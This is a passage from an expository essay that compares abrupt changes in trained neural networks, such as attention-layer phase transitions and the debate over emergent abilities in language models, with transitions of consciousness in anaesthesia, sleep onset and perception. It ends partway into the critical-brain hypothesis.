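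### Transitions in what a network learns

The weights in Hopfield's network come from a formula, but those in most modern networks come from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a set of examples. Physicists can treat training as another problem about many interacting parts, with the weights in place of the spins and the error in place of the energy. The control parameter is often the number of examples divided by the number of weights.

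They had applied this to simple networks for decades before anyone applied it to attention, the main ingredient of today's language models. These models represent each token (a word or word fragment) by a vector, a long list of numbers. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of all the tokens in the text, and computes the weights from those vectors. Each attention "head" has its own set of weights.

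Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, trained a one-head attention layer to imitate a second layer whose weights they had chosen. The second layer mixed tokens partly by content and partly by position, with position accounting for 30% of the mixture in the main example. Each sentence had two tokens, each a random vector of d numbers, and the first layer had d adjustable weights. In the theory, d and the number of examples go to infinity at a fixed ratio, while sentence length stays fixed.

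One order parameter measures the overlap between the learned weights and the weights that pick out content in the second layer, and the other measures their overlap with the vector that marks position. The training error has two valleys. In the content valley the first overlap is positive and the second is zero, and in the positional valley the reverse is true. With few examples per weight, the positional valley is lower. Above a critical ratio of examples to weights, the content valley is lower, so the best solution switches abruptly. Below the critical ratio, the attention layer does worse than a plain linear model that can use only position, but with enough data it does better.

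Numerical experiments with d = 1,000 agreed well with the theory. The overlaps also clustered more tightly around single values as d rose from 10 to 500, as expected if the transition sharpens with size. But Cui and colleagues got training to reach the lower valley by starting it nearby, which for the content valley meant starting from the answer. From a random start, training could end in either valley or get stuck somewhere else. The theory therefore gives the best solution for each amount of data but doesn't predict whether training will find it.

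This example also shows why a larger network is not necessarily closer to a transition. With 1,500 examples and d = 1,000, the ratio of examples to d is 1.5. Doubling d without adding examples halves the ratio to 0.75, which moves the layer away from the threshold.

The type of transition can depend on a design detail. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied how a single attention head learns to copy the preceding token. This is the first step of an induction head, a two-step mechanism that lets a language model continue a repeated sequence. After reading "A B" and later another "A", the model predicts "B".

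The calculation combines how well an attention pattern fits the training data with how many settings of the weights would produce that pattern. The result is analogous to the free energy of a magnet, which combines energy with the number of arrangements. As the number of training sequences grows, the fit counts for more. The calculation first takes the limit of infinitely long vectors, and then the limit in which the sequence length and the assumed noise in the data go to infinity together. The two order parameters measure how strongly the head attends to all tokens equally and how strongly it attends to the token it should copy.

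Lavie and colleagues compared two versions of the head. In the simpler version, called linear attention, the weights can be negative. Reversing the sign of the whole attention pattern leaves the free energy unchanged, as reversing every spin does in a magnet. In their main example, this symmetry breaks at about 23 training sequences, and the head starts to attend equally to all tokens, with a strength that grows continuously from zero. Copying gradually replaces this uniform attention at around 300 to 400 sequences, but this second change is not a phase transition because the symmetry is already broken.

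The other version uses softmax, the rule in standard language models, which makes all attention weights positive and sum to one, so the head always attends to something and there is no sign to reverse. It attends to all tokens equally until about 300 sequences, when copying jumps in a first-order transition. Networks trained with Adam, a standard training algorithm, matched both predictions closely. All the softmax runs reached the lowest valley. For linear attention, Lavie and colleagues report only the runs that reached it.

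They conclude that an ability that arrives by a first-order transition gives no advance sign in measurable quantities, whereas a continuous transition comes with growing fluctuations that someone could monitor. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to forecast what a model will be able to do. But their formula predicts the threshold from sequence length and vocabulary size, so someone with the theory could predict such a transition. So far, the theory covers only one layer and one task.

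In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analysed attention layers with several heads. In their model, each sequence contains one informative token among random ones, and the layer has to find it. In one version, part of this token's signal has a fixed sign and another part has a random sign in each sequence. A head that gives a high score to one sign gives a low score to the other, so two heads can do better than one if each detects a different sign. They take the vector length and the number of sequences to infinity at a fixed ratio, while the number of heads stays fixed. The order parameters are the overlaps between each head and each hidden feature of the signal.

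The heads start out interchangeable because the layer averages their outputs. As the data increase, the overlaps change abruptly and the heads specialize. If the features differ in strength, the layer learns them in a cascade of transitions, strongest first. With little data and only a weak penalty on large weights, the symmetry between the heads also breaks, but the layer gains no ability. Each head fits only chance patterns in its training examples and matches no real feature.

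The calculation assumes that the error landscape has a property called replica symmetry, which nobody has proved for this kind of problem, though simulations support it. Catteau and colleagues also trained a small version of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words, on datasets of different sizes. They measured how often its best attention head linked a word to the word it depends on grammatically. That score rose sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes, along with abrupt changes in the model's error. These results resemble the theory qualitatively, but showing that the rise is a phase transition in the strict sense would require repeating the experiment with larger and larger networks and finding that the rise gets steeper.

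None of these theories takes the number of layers or heads to infinity. The phase transitions become sharp as the vectors get longer and the amount of data grows, while the architecture stays small enough to analyse. Language models have grown in layers, heads, vector length and data all at once.

### Abrupt abilities in large language models

The best-known claims about full-sized language models rest on how test accuracy changes with model size. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which cited Anderson's *More Is Different*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. On many tests, accuracy stayed near the level of guessing as models grew and then rose steeply. *Large Language Models and Emergence* gives an example from a survey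 by Berti and colleagues. On sums with three-digit numbers, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) was right 1% of the time, one with 13 billion 8%, and one with 175 billion 80%.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a correct sum is p⁴, which stays small until p is quite high.

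| Parameters | Sums right | Accuracy per digit that would produce this |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The middle column seems to show a sudden gain and the right-hand column steady progress, although both describe the same models. The table has only three model sizes, with none between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so it cannot establish a jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with scores that give credit for partly correct answers, most of the curves became smooth. They acknowledged that some real discontinuities might exist. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence*, other researchers have questioned how far the smooth results generalize.

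The reply shows that an abrupt change in a test score is not enough to establish a transition, but a smooth change does not rule one out. The energy of an Ising magnet does not jump at the critical temperature, so someone who measured only the energy could easily miss the start of magnetism. Physicists choose the order parameter by working out what distinguishes the two phases, and nobody has done that for a test score.

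The horizontal axis of these plots is also a problem. To confirm a phase transition in a magnet, physicists vary the temperature of magnets of several sizes and check whether the magnetization changes more steeply in the larger ones. A plot of accuracy against model size uses size in place of temperature, so this check is impossible.

A network of fixed size avoids that confusion. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports on a model with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write, one character at a time, from about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. Noah Hong and Tao Hong trained it five times from different random starts, each time for 600 passes, and sampled its output along the way. Around passes 230 to 250, the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, the variety of wrong words peaked and then collapsed,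 and the fragments "y" and "yo" gave way to "you". The ordinary measure of training error changed smoothly throughout.

The preprint's main statistic is the index of dispersion, the variance of a count divided by its mean. Hong and Hong split the output into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. An index of 1 means that words of that kind are scattered at random, and a lower index means they are spread more regularly. Early in training, the correct words had an index near 1 and the incorrect words had a low one, but afterwards the two had swapped. Hong and Hong treat this swap as an order parameter for a reorganization of the network.

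But the same swap would occur if each word in a fixed-length window were correct with probability q, independently of the rest, and q rose. The index would be 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones, which gives 0.9 and 0.1 at q = 10%, and 0.1 and 0.9 at q = 90%. The preprint also compares the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes rare independent events, and that comparison depends on q for the same reason. Several of the synchronized changes may therefore be one change, a rise in the share of correct words, measured in different ways.

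The growth in word length and the sharp drop in wrong words are still evidence that the model learned to spell fairly quickly. Hong and Hong argue that the brief increase in errors resembles a system crossing a barrier between two valleys. They did not examine the weights or attention patterns, though, and they leave to future work whether the change sharpens in larger models. The experiment shows that fast changes in learning do not require billions of parameters, but it does not show that these changes are phase transitions.

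### What would count as emergence inside a network

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell propose a stricter test, under which a system shows emergence when its parts reorganize in a way that allows a new, shorter description, with coarse-grained variables that predict its behaviour without the details. Fluid dynamics describes molecules this way, using density and pressure to predict a flow without tracking each particle. An abrupt change in what a model can do is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. For example, a computer program that lacks its final loop fails completely until a programmer adds it, but that sudden success isn't usually called emergence.

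They also object to treating "scale" as a control parameter. Temperature is a single quantity, while scale combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data, both of which have complicated internal structure. A model can learn very different things from two datasets of the same size. The solvable models partly avoid this objection because their examples, unlike human writing, are all random draws from one distribution, so only the number of examples matters.

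Third, they distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" emergence. In a knowledge-out system, complicated order arises from simple parts following simple rules. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of how silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed or trained it to. In a knowledge-in system, such as an organism, a brain or a language model, learning or evolution has adjusted each part separately, using structure already present in the environment. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell accept that emergence can occur in such systems. But if training has in effect programmed a behaviour into a network, observing the behaviour tells us little, and researchers must find the new variables inside the network.

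Hopfield's network suggests that the distinction applies better to properties than to whole systems. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell list this type of memory as an example of knowledge-in emergence, and the stored patterns do come from outside. But the limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron follows from the interactions, as a magnet's critical temperature does. The overlap is also the kind of variable they ask for, since it describes the recall of a memory without listing the state of each neuron.

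The solvable attention models meet the test too, because a few overlaps are enough to predict their error. The 2022 results on addition do not meet it, and neither does the small model trained on Shakespeare, because in both cases the evidence is limited to the output. For large models, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell find the evidence suggestive but incomplete. They discuss several candidates:

- As some networks grow, their error on new data falls, rises and then falls again. Ordinary linear regression can do the same, so this pattern alone is no evidence of emergence. They are more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who found that the peak in the error coincides with a change in the statistics of the network's weights.
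- In another study, a drop in a language model's error coincided with the appearance of an internal structure for syntax. The grammatical attention that Catteau and colleagues measured in BERT is a structure of this kind.
- A network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. No increase in size was involved. A later study, however, described the network's internal model as a large bag of separate rules of thumb, which would make it less of a compression than it first seemed.

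The distinction also matters for claims about machine consciousness. Fluent talk about feelings is a clear example of a knowledge-in property. Human writing is full of descriptions of pain and pleasure, so a model trained on it will produce them whether or not any new collective state has formed inside it.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) defends the opposite view, that the abilities of language models are emergent in the same sense as phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology. Each artificial neuron does simple, well-understood arithmetic, but nobody can predict from it what a network of billions of neurons will be able to do. The ability to recognize a cat belongs to no single neuron or layer. Havlík also points out that networks are extremely sensitive to their initial weights. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing one initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can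 have the same effect on training as choosing all the weights afresh.

Havlík is right that the ability to recognize cats is a property of the whole network, and by the definition used here that makes it emergent. But he describes emergent phenomena in general as "brute empirical facts", which suggests something stronger than his examples support. A computer derives a trained network's output from its weights by arithmetic every time the network runs, so this is weak emergence, however little insight the arithmetic gives. Sensitivity to tiny changes also doesn't make a network resemble a phase of matter. In a large cold magnet, the details of individual spins stop mattering to the behaviour of the whole. If a tiny change leads training to very different weights but a similar ability, the ability might be a good collective variable because it survives the change, not because the weights are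 sensitive to it.

### Consciousness as a jammed phase

Ouyang's proposal that consciousness is a jammed phase starts from sound physics from earlier research on grains and traffic. In three-dimensional computer simulations, soft spheres do not touch at low density. When they fill about 64% of the space, the average number of contacts per sphere jumps from zero to six and the packing becomes rigid. Above that density, the number of additional contacts grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold. The exact threshold differs between small packings, but the differences shrink as the number of spheres grows. Researchers have therefore tested how jamming depends on system size, a check that is missing for the abilities of language models.

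The preprint also reviews a model of buses on a circular route. A bus that falls behind finds more waiting passengers, which slows it further, so the buses bunch up. The model has a strict phase transition only in the limit where passengers arrive infinitely rarely. At any ordinary rate, the bunching sets in smoothly, though it can look abrupt.

The claims about language models rest on treating words as grains and computation as cooling, and do not follow from any of the equations for spheres or buses. The words are supposed to occupy a volume proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data.

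The density of grains rises when someone adds more grains or squeezes the container. Training on more text normally adds no words to a model's vocabulary, and the preprint does not explain why it would make the existing ones larger. Jamming also requires grains to touch, and a pair of word representations has no obvious equivalent of touching. The rule of six contacts in three dimensions amounts to two per dimension, so words represented by lists of 1,000 numbers would need an average of 2,000 contacts each. This could be a testable prediction if the preprint defined a contact. The preprint lists the contact rule as a feature that grains and neural networks share, but does not count contacts in any network.

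Ouyang also claims that the temperature and density axes correspond precisely to the scaling laws of language models, in which error falls as a power of model size, data and computation. Near jamming, however, quantities vary as a power of the distance from a threshold. Error in the scaling laws varies as a power of the size itself, and no particular size is special, so its smooth decline is poor evidence for a phase transition.

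The preprint never measures consciousness or proposes a way to tell a conscious network from an unconscious one, except by general ability. Ouyang leaves even the search for signs of a critical point in real language models to future work. He justifies the name by arguing that in the jammed phase the words become correlated over long distances and can no longer be separated, as the parts of a conscious experience seem to form a unity. But jammed sand also has long-range correlations, and it resists a push as a single body. So either a jammed heap of sand is conscious, or a language model would need something more than jamming to be conscious, which the preprint does not identify.

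## Abrupt changes of consciousness in anaesthesia, sleep and perception

Nobody knows how to check whether a language model has any experience, but most people lose consciousness every night and regain it every morning. Anaesthetists cause a similar loss with a drug whose dose they control. If consciousness behaves like a phase of matter, the drug should act like temperature or an external field. Brain activity should jump at some dose as the drug is increased and jump back at a lower dose as it is reduced, and its fluctuations should grow as the jump approaches. Researchers have looked for all of these signs.

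### A model of the cortex with two stable states

*Modelling general anaesthesia as a first-order phase transition in the cortex* (Steyn-Ross, Steyn-Ross and Sleigh, 2004) describes the loss of consciousness as a jump in the average voltage across the membranes of cortical neurons. *A phase-transition model for general anesthesia* (Steyn-Ross and Steyn-Ross) explains that this is a mean-field model. Each neuron responds to the average activity of the others, as each spin does in Weiss's magnet. The modelled drug, like propofol, strengthens the signals that inhibit neurons.

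A much simpler equation, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows why such a model jumps. Let a be the activity of the cortex as a fraction of its maximum and d the level of the drug:

a = 1/(1 + e^(2 + d − 6a))

The term 6a is the excitation each neuron receives from the rest, 2 is a fixed threshold, and d is the extra inhibition from the drug. As in the magnet equation, the unknown appears on both sides, here because active neurons keep one another active.

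| Drug level | Activity as the drug increases | Activity as the drug decreases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The active state disappears above a drug level of 1.415, and the quiet state disappears below 0.585. Both are stable between these levels, so the model shows hysteresis. A bifurcation is a sudden change in a system's stable states as a parameter varies. Both disappearances are fold bifurcations, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish. Substituting m = 2a − 1 turns the equation into that of the mean-field magnet at two thirds of its critical temperature, with an external field of (1 − d)/2.

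The equation also shows why fluctuations should grow near the jump. With no drug, one round of feedback cuts a small disturbance to about 12% of its size. At a drug level of 1.4, one round leaves 87%, and the disturbance takes about 16 rounds to shrink to a tenth. Random disturbances therefore last longer and pile up, an effect called critical slowing down.

Steyn-Ross and colleagues predict that electrical fluctuations in the cortex will become larger, slower and more correlated in time and space as a patient approaches unconsciousness, and that the return to consciousness will have a separate critical point. They say clinical evidence is accumulating for all these predictions, including a surge of low-frequency power in the EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp). But large, slow waves are also normal in a deeply anaesthetized brain, so the surge supports the model only if it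 is tied to the moment of transition and not just to sedation.

In an earlier paper, *Toward a theory of the general-anesthetic-induced phase transition of the cerebral cortex*, Steyn-Ross, Steyn-Ross and colleagues (2001) took the comparison with physics further. They calculated that the entropy of the cortex drops abruptly when the patient loses consciousness, releasing something like latent heat, and saw support for this in measurements that Stullken and colleagues published in 1977. They present this as an analogy, and a living cortex constantly consumes energy, so it is never in the equilibrium that ordinary thermodynamics assumes.

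In this model, the unconscious state is the ordered one. This fits Searle's remark that a brain loses consciousness much as water freezes, with consciousness corresponding to the liquid. Comparing consciousness with solidity, or expecting it to begin when a symmetry breaks, reverses the analogy.

Sleigh told Physics World that anaesthesia works on all animals with nervous systems, which suggests to him that it is a generic phenomenon researchers can model quite abstractly. That is a reasonable basis for a simple model, but establishing universality in the physicist's sense would require showing that different nervous systems share critical exponents.

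### The lag between blood and brain

A patient usually wakes at a lower drug concentration than the one that put them under. But anaesthetists usually know the concentration in the blood, and the concentration in the brain lags behind it. Suppose they raise the blood level by 0.1 units a minute and later lower it at the same rate, and the patient loses consciousness at a blood level of 1.5 and regains it at 0.5. If the brain level runs five minutes behind, it was 1.0 both times, so the brain shows no hysteresis. If it runs three minutes behind, it was 1.2 at the loss and 0.8 at the recovery, so the brain does show hysteresis.

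The blood readings fit both explanations. The encyclopedia article *General anaesthesia* explains that modellers usually choose the lag that makes the gap between the two paths disappear. This assumes that the brain has no real hysteresis, and would hide any that exists. Changing the speed would distinguish the two explanations. At half the speed, the five-minute lag predicts blood levels of 1.25 and 0.75, while the three-minute lag with real hysteresis predicts 1.35 and 0.65. Holding each dose long enough for the brain to catch up would be a better test.

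### Hysteresis in mice and flies

Friedman, Sun and colleagues (2010), in *A Conserved Behavioral State Barrier Impedes Transitions between Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness and Wakefulness*, did this with mice and fruit flies. They gave 48 mice an anaesthetic gas, raised the concentration in small steps and then lowered it, and waited 15 minutes at each step. They counted a mouse as anaesthetized when it lost its righting reflex, meaning it no longer turned itself over after being placed on its back, and a fly when it stopped moving for at least five minutes. The table gives the concentration, as a percentage of the air or oxygen the animals breathed, at which half of them lost or regained the response.

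| Animals and gas | Loss of response | Return of response |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, halothane | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Mice, isoflurane | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Flies, halothane | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Flies, isoflurane | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Mice without noradrenaline, isoflurane | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Their normal siblings, isoflurane | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Flies with a *Shaker* mutation, isoflurane | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Their normal siblings, isoflurane | 0.39 | 0.27 |

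To rule out a lag, Friedman and colleagues killed some of the mice at each of the two halfway concentrations and measured the gas in their brains. The brains contained significantly less gas when the response returned than when it was lost. Flies provide an even better check because air reaches their tissues directly through branching tubes. Their chambers reached a new concentration in about 18 seconds, and each step lasted five minutes.

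The mutations also suggest that the cause is in the brain. Mice that cannot make noradrenaline, a chemical that promotes wakefulness, lost the reflex at a slightly lower concentration than their siblings but regained it only at a much lower one. Restoring the chemical in the brain brought the two concentrations back to 0.86 and 0.79. The *Shaker* mutation, which makes flies sleep less, nearly closed the gap between the two concentrations. Neither mutation had an obvious effect on how the animals took up the gas.

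Friedman and colleagues call this resistance to changing state neural inertia, and describe their results as evidence for a first-order phase transition. The hysteresis is convincing, but other mechanisms could also produce it. *The Inert Brain* explains neural inertia as a form of sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking. In the fly experiments, the fitted curves for recovery levelled off at 63% of flies with halothane and 69% with isoflurane, which suggests that about a third were still motionless at the lowest concentrations. Some of these may have recovered without moving, since a fly that did so would look the same as an anaesthetized one.

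The size of the effect also varies widely. With isoflurane, normal mice regained the reflex at a concentration only 8% below the one at which they had lost it. *Electroencephalographic Evidence for Individual Neural Inertia in Mice That Decreases With Time* describes an effect that fades over time. This does not rule out a first-order transition, since a magnet in the higher of two valleys also escapes eventually. But an animal's position between the two curves may depend partly on how long the experimenter waits.

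*Characterization of Phase Transition in the Thalamocortical System* recorded electrical activity in the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain for sensory signals. It also found that losing consciousness took a higher concentration of anaesthetic than regaining it, this time within individual brains. The study used the strength of a shared oscillation as its order parameter, assuming that the oscillation reflects how much the thalamus blocks information.

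In 2010 Friedman and colleagues said that nobody had yet tested people carefully for hysteresis with the drug held at steady levels. Later human studies have used behaviour, EEG and functional MRI, and the 2022 study of individual mice describes their results as variable. So far the evidence for hysteresis is strong in animals, judged by whether they stop moving, and mixed in people, who can say what they remember.

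### The tipping point before sleep

Theorists have long expected falling asleep to involve a switch similar to the one in anaesthesia. One group of neurons promotes waking, another promotes sleep, and each inhibits the other. Whichever group is more active silences the other, so the pair has two stable states, like an electrical flip-flop.

Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025), in *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, tested this idea on EEG recordings from 1,011 people, whose average age was 69. They cut each recording into overlapping six-second pieces and calculated 50 features of each piece, such as the power in different frequency bands, so that each piece became a point in a 50-dimensional space. They measured how far each point lay from that person's typical position in the first ten minutes of sleep, and called this the sleep distance. They defined sleep onset as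 the first full minute of stage N2, a stage of established sleep.

On average, the sleep distance stayed fairly steady until about ten minutes before sleep onset and then dropped steeply. The equation for a fold fitted the average curve closely, with an R² of 0.96 (a perfect fit would be 1), and placed the tipping point 4.5 minutes before sleep onset. When Li and colleagues fitted individuals, the average R² was 0.69 among the 603 people for whom the fit worked and who stayed properly asleep afterwards. The sleep distance also became more variable and more strongly correlated with its recent past before the drop, as expected from critical slowing down.

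The drop vanished when Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false onset halfway through the wait for sleep, so lining everyone up at sleep onset is unlikely to have created it. But they did not compare the fold with other models, and acknowledge that another might fit equally well. Any smooth S-shaped curve can look like a blurred step. A fold also predicts hysteresis, meaning that waking up should follow a different path from falling asleep, but they leave that test to future work.

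A second group of 36 younger people slept in a laboratory for 267 nights in all. Their average tipping point came 3.4 minutes before sleep onset. Li and colleagues used one night from each person to locate that person's sleep state, then tracked the sleep distance on their other nights as if in real time. They report an average accuracy above 0.95.

That figure is easy to misread because it is the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual curves, which is high for almost any two curves that stay positive. For example, if the sleep distance is 6 for half an hour and then 2 for the last five minutes, a flat line has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with that curve, even though it predicts that the person never gets closer to sleep.

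The prediction of the tipping point is more informative. The predicted tipping point came on average 0.8 minutes later than the one from a fit to the whole night, with a standard deviation of 2.1 minutes. That is accurate enough to be useful, since people in this group took 42 minutes on average to fall asleep. But the prediction failed on 13% of the nights, and on some others the person crossed the threshold and drifted back.

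The tipping point also does not match the usual border between waking and sleeping. In the older group, 71% of tipping points came while scorers still classed the person as awake. In the younger group, scored by different rules, 69% came in the lightest stage of sleep. The back of the brain tipped about a minute before the front. Nobody asked the sleepers what they were experiencing at the tipping point.

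### Heard and unheard sounds

Anaesthesia and sleep change whether someone is conscious at all, but a different kind of switch happens in people who are awake. If a faint sound is played many times at the same volume, a listener will hear it on some occasions and miss it on others. The brain could respond with two distinct levels of activity, or its response could vary gradually, with the listener counting the sound as heard when the response passes some threshold.

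The average response cannot distinguish a two-level response from a graded one. Suppose a heard sound produces activity of 10 and an unheard sound produces 0, with a standard deviation of 2 around each value. If the listener hears half the sounds, the average is 5 and the overall standard deviation is about 5.4. If every sound instead produced activity of about 5, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be 2. With a two-level response, variability therefore peaks near the threshold of hearing and is lower for sounds that the listener always or never hears.

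In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) looked for that peak in 20 people. They recorded EEG from 64 electrodes while playing two French vowels at five volumes against continuous noise, with 160 trials at each volume. In one session the listeners named each vowel and rated how audible it was. In the other they ignored the sounds and did unrelated tasks.

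For about the first quarter of a second after each sound, the variability of the brain response stayed level or rose slightly with volume. After that, it peaked at volumes near threshold. Sergent and colleagues fitted several models to the single trials, and the one with two levels of activity clearly fit best between 250 and 700 milliseconds. Activity in this period also predicted which faint sounds the listener would report hearing. Given one heard and one unheard sound, the method ranked them correctly more than 75% of the time, although it had not been trained on the listeners' answers.

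The peak in variability also appeared in the session without a task, at slightly higher volumes, so it is less likely to be a sign of deciding what to answer. Sergent and colleagues occasionally interrupted this session to ask listeners what was on their mind, and 19% of the time they said it was the sound. The preceding brain activity predicted those answers better than chance. The P300, a well-known brain wave, disappeared when there was no task, so it probably reflects the decision and not the hearing.

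The experiment is good evidence that late brain activity splits into two levels, but "bifurcation" here refers to the two clusters of trials. Sergent and colleagues did not raise and lower the volume to look for hysteresis, or identify the feedback that would hold each state in place. Wandering attention could also produce two clusters, with a weak response when the listener is distracted and a stronger one otherwise, provided that loud sounds always recapture attention.

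### Ignition in the global workspace

Sergent and colleagues interpret the split with global neuronal workspace theory. According to this theory, people become conscious of something when information about it spreads suddenly through a network linking distant brain regions, including the prefrontal cortex, a process called ignition. The regions excite one another, so a strong enough signal sustains itself and a weaker one dies out, much as activity does in the cortex equation above.

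*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the two theories against each other. Advocates of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic recordings from outside the head and, in 34 patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

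The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after an image appeared and another after it disappeared, since the viewer's experience changes both times. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it was able to detect it. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, but they came too early. Prefrontal activity also carried information about whether an image was a face or an object, but none of the three methods found information there about which face or object it was.

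The rival, integrated information theory, holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network influence one another as a whole. One of its main predictions was lasting synchrony among areas at the back of the brain, but the researchers did not find this either.

The missing second burst matters most for the comparison with phases. An image vanishing from a screen is an obvious change in experience, so there should have been a second burst if every such change required prefrontal ignition. Its absence is evidence against the idea that the whole network flips whenever someone's experience changes. It does not refute Sergent and colleagues, because every image was clearly visible and the experiment never tested the threshold between seeing and not seeing. It also does not rule out a single ignition when an image appears.

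### Why a bifurcation is not yet a phase transition

The jump, hysteresis and critical slowing down that these studies tested for can establish at most a bifurcation, not a phase transition. A light switch also jumps between two stable positions and shows hysteresis, but it has only one moving part. A phase transition comes from the interactions of very many parts and gets sharper as their number grows.

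Mean-field equations can have a fold even where the real system has no transition, as with the line of spins. The model of Steyn-Ross and colleagues therefore shows that the cortex would jump if its behaviour depended only on averages. Whether a real cortex does so depends on how its neurons connect.

Comparing mice with fruit flies does not test whether the transition to anaesthesia sharpens with system size, as a phase transition should, even though a mouse has about 70 million neurons and a fly about 140,000. From the slopes that Friedman and colleagues report, halothane had to rise by about 15% to take the proportion of anaesthetized mice from 10% to 90%, and by about 45% for flies. These ranges mostly reflect differences between individual animals, whereas finite-size rounding in a mean-field system of either size would be well under 1%.

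The most useful prediction of Steyn-Ross and colleagues is that fluctuations should become correlated over longer distances, because distance has no meaning in a system with only one or two parts. Scalp recordings test this poorly because the skull blurs the signals, so nearby electrodes record similar signals in any case. Recordings from many points inside the cortex as the drug level slowly rises would be a better test.

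The switch for sleep could consist of two small groups of neurons deep in the brain that inhibit each other, and the rest of the brain would follow them. This would explain the tipping point that Li and colleagues found, with no need for a collective transition in the cortex. *Genetic and Anatomical Basis of the Barrier Separating Wakefulness and Anesthetic-Induced Unresponsiveness* likewise describes waking and sleeping as a biological switch in which hysteresis prevents small disturbances from changing the state. Evolution may have favoured such a switch because an animal that flickered between waking and sleeping would be in danger.

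Some evidence does point to the cortex itself. Other researchers, cited in the work on individual mice, have seen equivalents of neural inertia in slices of cortex, which have no connection to those deep groups. But few people would suppose that a slice of cortex is conscious, so if a slice can show hysteresis, hysteresis is not a sign of consciousness. Werner's claim that subjectivity arises in phase transitions needs evidence both that the transitions are collective and that experience comes and goes with them.

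### Reports and behaviour in place of experience

These experiments measured the righting reflex in mice, movement in flies and an EEG pattern in sleepers, not experience itself. Each of these measures can change without a matching change in experience. People dream while they lie still and don't respond, so a sleeper past the tipping point may have lost contact with the room without losing experience. A drug that paralysed a mouse would abolish its righting reflex even if the mouse were awake. Nobody knows whether flies have experiences, so their hysteresis is evidence about arousal but may not be evidence about consciousness.

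Sergent and colleagues came closest to measuring experience because their listeners could describe it. Listeners rated audibility on an 11-point scale, and their ratings at threshold still fell into two clusters, one near zero and one above the middle. This is better evidence than yes-or-no answers, which can take only two values. However, the instructions may have contributed to the clustering, since they told listeners to answer zero when they heard nothing and to use the left half of the scale when they were unsure whether there had been a vowel. The questions about mind-wandering avoided a task but still relied on reports, and a listener could have heard a sound and forgotten it before the question came.

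Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review of how researchers test theories of consciousness, make a related point about ignition. A theory of when information becomes available throughout the brain is a theory of access, meaning what a person can use and report. Its success "says nothing directly about phenomenality", their term for experience. They also doubt that access and experience are as separate as some philosophers think, since no measurement could establish an experience that has no effect on what the person can do or say. The same difficulty affects the unheard vowels. On those trials, late brain activity looked the same as when there was no sound, and the listeners reported nothing, but a faint, unreported experience would have produced the same data.

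## Whether the waking brain sits near a critical point

The studies of anaesthesia and sleep looked for a jump from one state of the brain to another. Some neuroscientists think a healthy waking brain always stays close to a transition without crossing it, an idea called the critical brain hypothesis. Some of its supporters also think people lose consciousness when their brains move too far from the critical point in either direction.

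### Avalanches in a branching network

The simplest model behind the hypothesis is a branching process, in which each active neuron makes σ (sigma) others fire one step later, on average. If σ is 0.9, ten active neurons trigger about nine, which trigger about eight, and so on until the activity dies out. If σ is 1.1, the activity grows until few resting neurons remain. If σ is 1, the average number of active neurons stays constant. σ is the control parameter, and σ = 1 is the critical point between a silent phase and an active one.

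Neuroscientists call a single burst of this kind a neuronal avalanche. Suppose each neuron has two targets and makes each of them fire with probability σ/2. At σ = 1, an active neuron has a 25% chance of setting off no others, a 50% chance of setting off one and a 25% chance of setting off two. The table gives the chance that an avalanche started by one neuron reaches a given size, in a network so large that no neuron fires twice.

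| σ | Average number active after 50 steps | At least 10 neurons | At least 100 | At least 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 23% | 1.2% | 1 in 12 million |
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 11% | 3.6% |
| 1.1 | 117 | 49% | 34% | 33% |

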